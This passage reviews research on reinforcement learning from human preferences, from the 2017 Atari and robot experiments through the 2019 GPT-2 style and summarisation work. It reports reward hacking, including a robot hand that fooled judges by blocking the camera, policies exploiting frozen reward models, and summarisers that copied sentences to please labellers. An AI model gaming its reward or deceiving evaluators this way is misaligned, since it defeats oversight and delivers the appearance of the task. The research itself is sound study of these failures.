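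On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers do not explain why, but disagreement between models is only a rough guide to a question's value. For example, three models may disagree about a strange movement that the policy will never make again.

### When the judge is wrong

In Pong, the reward model was wrong about behaviour that nobody had judged, but OpenAI's announcement also describes a failure in which the judges were wrong. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera. The judges approved because the hand appeared to be grasping the object.

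More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because even a reward model that predicted the judges' answers perfectly would have rewarded the fake grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges see depth. The fix depended on somebody noticing that the grasp was fake and having a simple way to make that visible. OpenAI concluded more generally that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of "what behaviors look correct".

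### How firm are the results?

Every curve for human feedback in the paper comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels and the true reward average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. This matters a good deal in reinforcement learning, because two runs with identical settings but different random numbers can end very differently. Near the end of his project, Rahtz returned to his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and ran three copies with settings that had worked before, but only one succeeded. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues later criticised the field for comparing algorithms on a handful of runs while ignoring the statistical uncertainty, which they attribute to the amount of computation that benchmarks such as Atari require.

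Contractors supplied the human labels for only six of the eight robot tasks. One of the researchers labelled the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

Luck is unlikely to explain why the method did well on most of the fifteen tasks, especially as the repeated runs with synthetic labels support the same conclusion. The results for particular games and robots are much less certain. The findings that training with human labels did better than training with synthetic labels on Ant, did better than training on the game's score on Enduro, and failed on Q\*bert each rest on one run with human labels. All the tasks were also simple compared with anything people would want a robot to do. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's co-authors, acknowledged at the time in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind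 double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments.

### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

The method assumes that a person prefers the clip with more total reward. Another conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper doubted this, suspecting that people respond to something closer to value, which in reinforcement learning means the total reward expected from a situation onwards.

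Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) developed this suspicion into a detailed objection in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The team included both creators of TAMER, Knox and Stone. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car narrowly avoids a crash and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the first clip doesn't include the coming crash. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

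They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Suppose a van loses 1 point for each step it takes and starts five steps from its destination, so that $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination. It has lost 2 points and will lose at least 3 more, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. In the other clip it takes two steps away. It has lost 2 points and will lose at least 7 more, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the 2017 formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. Putting regret into the same formula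 gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal behaviour. If people judge by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. In one example, an action has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. Someone who judges outcomes without error prefers the win to the 0 and the 0 to the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so their preferences don't reveal which it is. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10.

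Another case arises because comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step. Suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the van reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every step makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. The constant does no harm if every run has the same length, since it then adds the same total to each. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano's team, so often used runs of fixed length. The 2017 paper gives a different reason, that early endings would reveal the goal, but removing them also avoided this problem.

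To see how people judge, Knox's team recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks were worth a point or two. After playing, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had clearly misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

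Knox and colleagues then checked how well each rule predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Pure guessing scores 0.69, the summed-reward rule scored 0.62, and the regret rule scored 0.57. Regret did better, but neither rule predicted people especially well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, as only the regret rule predicts.

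The practical difference was smaller. When the researchers trained on about 180 or more comparisons at a time, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret rule did so more often. The team had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward rule's performance, and without that batch the rule produced policies worse than random driving.

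This is good evidence that summed reward poorly describes how people judge, at least in one small game, but weaker evidence that regret is the right replacement. The regret rule assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a beginner watching Q\*bert. It is also harder to use, because computing regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour under every reward tried during training. Knox's team had to approximate regret even on a grid.

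The 2017 instructions may also have brought the contractors' judgments closer to the summed-reward rule. Contractors were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge each clip only by what they saw in it. For the Atari games, they were also told that it didn't matter how the player had got into its situation. None of the 2017 experiments tested whether these instructions changed the answers.

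If the assumption is wrong, the method's success needs another explanation. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that if people judge by regret, the number the reward model learns for each step is close to the optimal advantage. This is 0 for the best available action and negative for any other, by the amount of long-run reward lost by taking it. Using the optimal advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged and makes learning much easier, because the number for each step already takes the future into account. On this view, the Enduro judges who preferred any progress towards passing a car were giving the reward model information about advantage.

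Knox and colleagues examine a weak point in this explanation. A reward model learns the advantage only approximately, and if it scores the best action slightly above 0 in some places, a loop can have a positive total reward. A policy trained on that reward can then get more by repeating the loop than by finishing the task. They found that correcting this error makes the mistaken assumption fairly harmless, though it would be simpler to skip reinforcement learning and take the highest-scoring action at each step. The preferences in these experiments came from a program that followed the regret rule, so the results explain the success of 2017 only to the extent that people follow that rule too.

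## What did the next experiments in games reveal, and why did the work turn to language?

A judge can reward only what the clips show, and the 2017 Atari runs began with clips of random play. Random play almost never reaches anything worth rewarding in some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of underground rooms. Many early pairs show two clips in which nothing useful happens, so the judge can only call a tie. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), also from DeepMind and OpenAI, dealt with this by having a person play the game first. The team also wanted to save human time, because comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

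### Demonstrations before comparisons

An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, which came to about 12 minutes of play for Breakout and 84 for Q\*bert. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. It plays the game, and a judge compares pairs of short clips.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons, as in 2017.
4. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
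5. The policy plays 100,000 steps, the judge compares new clips, and the reward model trains again. This step repeats 500 times.

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy-gradient methods of 2017 with a descendant of DQN. DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from a store of past experience. In this version the store held no rewards. Instead, the current reward model scored each batch when it was used, so even old experience was scored according to the latest version of the goal.

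An extra term in the loss kept the policy close to the expert. It penalizes the policy whenever the estimate for the expert's action is less than 1 above the estimate for any other action. If the expert jumped, and the estimates are 3.2 for jumping and 2.9 for going left, the gap is only 0.3. That leaves a shortfall of 0.7, and training adjusts the estimates to reduce it.

The researchers used six games from the 2017 paper and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because those three are hard to explore. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of judging at 750 an hour. They also tried budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. A program that knew the game's score supplied most of the labels. Contractors judged clips in one version of the experiment, with the two largest budgets.

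In some runs the researchers generated extra labels automatically by pairing clips of the policy's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's clip as the better one. They stopped using disagreement among several reward models to choose which clips people should compare, because it did no better than random choice and slowed training.

### How well did the combination play?

Ibarz and colleagues report that their method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and was strictly superhuman in two, Pong and Enduro, without using game rewards. In their results section, however, they count every game except Private Eye as a win, which would make eight. The scores below come from runs with 6,800 labels from the program plus those generated from the demonstrations. The last column shows the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

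| Game | Human demonstrator | Learned reward | Game's score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

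"Superhuman" here means better than this one demonstrator, who averaged eight points behind the computer opponent in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues call the expert's Enduro performance relatively poor. They do not count Breakout as superhuman, although the policy's average score there also exceeds the demonstrator's. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the policy learned to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. In the games the demonstrator played well, the policy remained far behind. Still, the Pong and Enduro results show that a policy trained with a learned reward can outperform the person it began by imitating, which imitation alone can hardly do.

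The demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. With comparisons alone, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, it did better with demonstrations and the smallest label budget than with the full budget and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and even a fifth of the recordings, usually a single round, helped considerably. In Enduro they hurt performance, because the loss kept pulling the policy towards a mediocre driver's play. In Private Eye, it was the comparisons that made the imitating policy much worse, unless the researchers added the free labels.

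### Judges who tried to help

In most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's. They worked better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Some of the shortfall came from mistakes by the contractors, who mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. To measure the effect, the researchers made the program answer wrongly at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little damage in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Few clips in that game contain any reward, so each wrong label probably spoils a larger share of the useful information.

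The rest came from judges rewarding what they thought would lead to success. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Play restarts with an easy hit after a miss, so the policy sometimes learned to miss the ball deliberately. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. The easiest way to avoid death is to attempt nothing, so the policy became passive.

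Judges also preferred clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This should have helped in games that are hard to explore, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated some fruitless behaviour indefinitely. If approaching a ladder earns credit, for example, a policy may do best by backing away and approaching it again. Credit for partial progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, but it seems safe only when the policy can't keep collecting it without finishing the task.

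Even a judge who makes no mistakes can only show in a comparison which clip is better, not by how much. Clips with rewards of 100 and 11 get the same label when each is compared with a clip with a reward of 10. The reward model can learn the difference between them only if it happens to see other pairs that link the two. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attributed this partly to the comparisons not capturing how much larger the reward is for bringing divers up than for shooting enemies. Another cause was that the penalty for ending a game was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time the submarine gains by staying down.

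### A frozen reward model

For each game, the researchers then took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made training easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found a loophole and the reward model's score then rose steeply while the game's score collapsed.

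Mistimed rewards made some of these loopholes possible. The learned reward generally tracked the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so it could come a little before or after the event that earned it. A policy can exploit this error if it can trigger the reward repeatedly without the event.

This result is more worrying than the endless Pong rallies of 2017, because these reward models had received labels throughout a run in which the first policy scored well, yet they still misled the next policy. This probably happened because a reward model needs to be right only about the behaviour its own policy tries, since the judge corrects errors as they come up. A new policy plays differently and encounters errors that the judge never had reason to correct.

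Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When the model kept receiving new labels, performance sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but it recovered. They concluded that continued feedback was effective at preventing this exploitation, which they called reward hacking, in Atari games. That holds for errors the judge can see and wants to correct. Continued feedback did not stop the policy from dropping the ball in Pong, where the judges' own preference for hits had created the incentive.

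### From games to tasks that people can't judge

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reproduced a curve from the frozen-model experiment and said that the exploitation of reward models may be the approach's greatest weakness. They still proposed using the approach far beyond games to create agents that behave as their users intend.

The plan assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A yes-or-no question is an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

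For some tasks, however, a person can't judge the outcome without help. The outcome may be a long piece of machine code, or have effects that show up only years later. Leike and colleagues proposed training simpler agents first and using them to assist the judge, which they called recursive reward modelling. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be far too slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People train these assistants with reward modelling too, on tasks that most educated readers could judge. The resulting novel-writing agent might then help to judge something harder.

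Leike and colleagues saw two ways this could fail. Small mistakes by the assistants might grow into larger ones at the next level, and any aspect of the novel that no assistant examines could turn out badly. They cautioned against reading the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. A commenter on the announcement, *New safety research agenda*, asked what was new, since Paul Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively. Leike and colleagues claimed novelty mostly for their more detailed account of the obstacles and possible remedies.

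Games offered little room to test such a scheme, because an assistant that summarises a plot has to write text that the judge can rely on. Leike and colleagues also hoped, without experiments to support it, that language would help with ordinary reward modelling. A user could give instructions and feedback in sentences, and could describe a bad outcome before it happened rather than penalising it afterwards. A reward model built around language might also generalise more predictably and be easier to inspect.

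### The reasons recorded at the time

OpenAI researchers had meanwhile made two related proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two systems to argue against each other in short statements, with a person judging which one gave the most true and useful information. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard task by combining solutions to easier parts of it.

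Debate would also need a reward model, because people can't judge every debate that training requires. Irving and colleagues suggested that a model trained on human verdicts, as in the 2017 work, should judge most of them. They eventually wanted debates in ordinary language, but wrote that dialogue systems were still far from human performance and hard to evaluate. Their first experiment therefore used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, each choosing pixels to support a different answer. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Amplification's first tests, on algorithmic problems, didn't involve conversation with people either.

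By 2019 pretrained language models had improved enough for OpenAI to try human feedback on text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave two main reasons. People often express complex information about values in language, so a system that has to learn complicated goals from them will probably need it. Language also matters particularly when a system must communicate with a person to help that person judge it better, as in debate, amplification and the recursive scheme. A more ordinary reason was that, for many language tasks, good example answers are scarce and automatic scores are poor measures of what people want. In OpenAI's post announcing the paper, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, the researchers described their aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

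These statements are good evidence of what the researchers intended, but the 2019 tasks were groundwork for those proposals and did not test them. The models continued short passages in a given style and summarised text, without any debates or assistants for the judge.

Only some of the researchers from the Atari experiments moved on to language. The 2019 paper had eight authors, all at OpenAI, and four of them (Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown and Geoffrey Irving) had worked on the 2017 or 2018 Atari experiments. Leike was still at DeepMind. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023).

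Amodei later recalled that "the whole reason" for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. But in the same conversation he agreed with a colleague that the safety team had also worked on scaling because it thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take its concerns seriously. So even by his own account, RLHF was not the only reason. His recollection fits Irving and colleagues' complaint in 2018 that dialogue systems were too weak, but it explains why OpenAI built larger models, not why it moved human feedback from games to text. Ziegler and colleagues described pretraining as an advance they could build on, and did not suggest that anyone had pursued it for the sake of human feedback.

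## What happened when the method was first applied to a language model?

Ziegler and colleagues trained a pretrained model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, it read a short passage from a book and continued it in a happy or vividly descriptive way. In the summarisation tasks, it condensed posts from the discussion site Reddit or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model did well on the style tasks with few labels. The labellers also liked the summaries very much, but the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source.

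### A prompt in place of a game

An Atari game responds to every move with a new screen, but nothing outside a language model responds while it writes a summary. The policy reads a prompt $x$, such as a Reddit post, and writes a complete text $y$. The reward model then gives the whole text a single score, whereas in 2017 it scored every step of a clip. The judges also see the whole text, which largely avoids the problem in Knox's example of the car heading for a wall, where the clip ended before the crash. But the reinforcement learning algorithm now has to work out which tokens contributed to the score.

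Labellers picked the best of four texts, because reading a prompt takes time and having four texts to choose from yields more information per reading. In an earlier version of the experiment, they had rated texts from 1 to 10. Even good labellers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as they got used to the policy's changing output. Knox and Stone had suspected a similar drift among TAMER's trainers.

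The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2. If the labeller chose text $y_b$ from $y_0$ to $y_3$, the loss was

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}\right]$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four items. If the texts score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the predicted chance that the labeller picks the first is $7.39 / 12.11 \approx 0.61$, and the loss if they do is about 0.49. If they pick one of the texts that scored 0, the loss is about 2.49. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. This must be a slip, because minimising that version would train the reward model to give the chosen text a low score.

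The policy began as another copy of GPT-2. For the style tasks, the researchers had first trained GPT-2 further on books. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Like TRPO, which was used in the 2017 work, PPO keeps each update small, but it uses a simpler technique that removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set limit. The policy wrote two million texts during training, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human labels. Because of this imbalance, the researchers could not get a single network to serve as both policy and reward model. Training the network on the labels enough to match its policy training made it overfit them.

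### Holding the policy close to GPT-2

As in the games, a policy that drifts far from what people have judged can exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues therefore charged the policy for moving away from the reference model, $\rho$, which is the model from which it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

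It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours texts that the reference model considers unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. To apply the charge, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score of each text:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's own texts, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for moving away from the original model.

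This objective has an exact solution. Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the expected reward for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The product $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one:

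$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, in which each text's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

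Suppose there are only two possible texts, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second text's weight is $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$ against 0.9 for the first, so the best policy writes the second text about 45 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight is $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}203$, and the best policy writes it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the same difference in score overrides the reference model almost completely.

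The formula also shows how the penalty suppresses nonsense. Suppose a string of gibberish is $e^{100}$ times less likely than an ordinary sentence under the reference model, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, those 5 points raise its relative probability by a factor of $e^{50}$, so the gibberish is still $e^{50}$ times less likely than the sentence.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains a language model on comparisons without reinforcement learning, also starts from this formula.

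### What happens without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from two earlier papers. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow some rules of composition. In the original network's melodies, 63 per cent of the notes fell in overlong runs of the same note. Training with the rules and a KL penalty cut this to almost zero. A second network, trained on the rules alone, also followed them but lost what it had learned from the songs. The original network gave the second network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would have given notes picked at random from the 38 options.

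Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The reward combined signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful replies and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, a chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, but users did not rate them higher in quality than the chatbot before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the penalty kept the language intact but could not make up for a reward that measured the wrong thing.

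Ziegler and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2, replacing human judgement with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, the policy answered different prompts with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Adding an entropy bonus made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish.

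The classifier also let the researchers check how close training came to the exact solution. They estimated the best policy's score by drawing many texts from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million texts, a smaller GPT-2 fell well short of the best score possible at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. In a separate test, a program chose whichever text the classifier scored higher. Training the policy on between 20,000 and 60,000 such choices worked almost as well as using the classifier's score directly.

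### Happy and descriptive text

For the style tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labellers judged only how happy or descriptive the continuation was, so the KL penalty had to keep it coherent and relevant to the passage. The penalty was therefore part of the task's definition as well as a safeguard.

The researchers set a target for the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model, and a simple rule adjusted the penalty weight, $\beta$, to reach it. If the divergence was above the target, $\beta$ rose by up to 2 per cent at each update, and if it was below, $\beta$ fell. The targets were 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference model, which is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

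The policy was trained using 5,000 labels, all on text that GPT-2 wrote before the policy's training began. Labellers preferred its continuations to the untuned model's for 88 per cent of passages when judging happiness and 86 per cent when judging descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 passages, with a majority vote of three labellers on each passage. Using four times as many labels made almost no difference, and neither did collecting labels while the policy trained. In one passage, three people approach a constable at a police station. Untuned GPT-2 continued with lines such as "May we speak to the police officer, sir?", while the trained policy had the constable smile and greet them.

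For 77 per cent of passages, labellers also preferred this policy to one trained on the review classifier. Their choices had therefore provided information about happy fiction that the classifier had not learned from product reviews. But these labellers came from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a policy has learned to please its labellers, but not whether they were judging what the researchers cared about.

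In one run meant to produce happy text, a programming change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce the text labellers liked least. This would normally have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy's output remained natural language. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run, as the Andon cord at Toyota lets a worker stop the production line.

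The bug shows a limit of the KL penalty, which keeps text fluent whatever the reward favours. Because of the penalty, the model produced fluent and offensive prose instead of the gibberish that the mistake would otherwise have caused.

### Summaries that copied

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 up to 500 tokens of a post or article, followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people online put before a summary. It then wrote up to 75 tokens. The main models used 60,000 labels, collected during training. The table gives the share of 1,024 posts or articles for which labellers preferred the main model's summary to the alternative.

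| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The same model, then trained on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| 60,000 labels, all on untuned GPT-2's summaries | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

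The paper's introduction gives a figure of 71 per cent, but the results for Reddit show 64. The figures for different numbers of labels show no clear trend, since the Reddit model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 but easily beat the one with 15,000. With more than a thousand posts, the random choice of posts would change a result by only a point or two. Variation between training runs is the likelier cause, because each model was trained only once.

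The 2019 model beat human-written summaries 96 per cent of the time, but this is less remarkable than it sounds because the model lost to the first three sentences of the source. The main model copied whole sentences, as the next table shows. The copying figures come from OpenAI's count of summary sentences that do not appear in the source. The researchers themselves judged the accuracy of 30 summaries from each set, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

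| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate references | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 labels only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Copying text from the source was an easy way to produce an accurate summary. The instructions told labellers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying. Models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one, so a labeller who cared most about accuracy had good reason to prefer copied text. Untuned GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and reinforcement learning made copying more common because the copied text was accurate.

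But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, by 97 per cent to 3 on Reddit and 89 to 11 on news. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking for copied sentences is much quicker than checking a paraphrase against a long post.

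Some of the Reddit reference summaries were also poor. The writers of the posts supplied them, often as a joke. The reference for a long post about the musician Emma Blackery is "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and almost anyone would prefer the post's opening sentences. Poor references may explain part of the result on Reddit, but they explain less of the result on news articles, whose references are ordinary prose.

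The trained model varied what it copied. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28 per cent of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2 per cent of those that opened with a greeting or a filler such as "okay". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this behaviour may not have come from the human labels.

The reward model and PPO worked as intended, since the policy produced what the labellers chose. The fault lay in the labellers' judgements, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. The automatic ROUGE score ranked the models differently. Among the GPT-2 variants, the model that combined imitation with human labels scored highest, and the model that copied heavily scored below plain imitation on both sets of texts. But ROUGE relies on the same references that the labellers disliked,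 so it can't show whether the labellers were right.

### A smaller experiment with separate judges

At the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, trained a summariser on a learned reward in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They fitted the reward model to existing crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and collected no labels of their own for training. They built the reward model on top of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, which they left unchanged.

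Böhm and colleagues first showed that ROUGE was a poor guide to the quality of summaries. Its correlation with human ratings was below 0.3 for summaries of the same article, and more than half of the summaries it marked as good were not good according to people. The learned reward reached a correlation of about 0.5 without using a reference summary. They fitted it both to the ratings directly and to the preferences those ratings implied. The preferences worked slightly better, the opposite of what Kreutzer and colleagues had found for translation.

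Reinforcement learning had much less freedom in this experiment because it only chose sentences from the article. One system extracted those sentences unchanged, and the other passed them to a second, fixed network to rephrase. Neither policy could drift into gibberish, so neither needed a KL penalty. But the rephrasing network made the kind of mistakes Ziegler's team saw. For example, one article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent, Mayweather.

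Five readers rated the extracted summaries of 30 articles 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems trained on ROUGE. Three readers rated the rephrased summaries of 20 articles 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. These samples are small, but the readers had not supplied the ratings behind the reward, so the test avoids the circularity that worried Ziegler and colleagues. The extraction result is weaker evidence about learning from human feedback alone, because that system also received a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which Ziegler's model could not beat as a summary.

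### Labels within half an hour

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their mixed results mainly on the quality of their labels, which came from freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Two freelancers who saw the same four texts picked the same one 38 per cent of the time for happy continuations and 46 per cent of the time for Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25 per cent in both cases. Two of the researchers agreed with each other just over 60 per cent of the time, so the questions were hard even for people who knew what they wanted. A labeller might have to choose, for example, between an accurate summary that missed the point and one that got the point but contained an error.

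On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a freelancer agreed only 38 per cent of the time, less often than two freelancers agreed with each other. The margins of error are wide, but the gap is consistent with the freelancers sharing a standard that the researchers did not. More labels from the same freelancers would average out careless mistakes but not the effect of such a shared standard.

Scale AI checked its freelancers by mixing in test questions on which trusted labellers had agreed. All the test questions used text from untuned GPT-2. As training changed the model, its output stopped resembling that text, so the freelancers could have told the test questions from the real ones.

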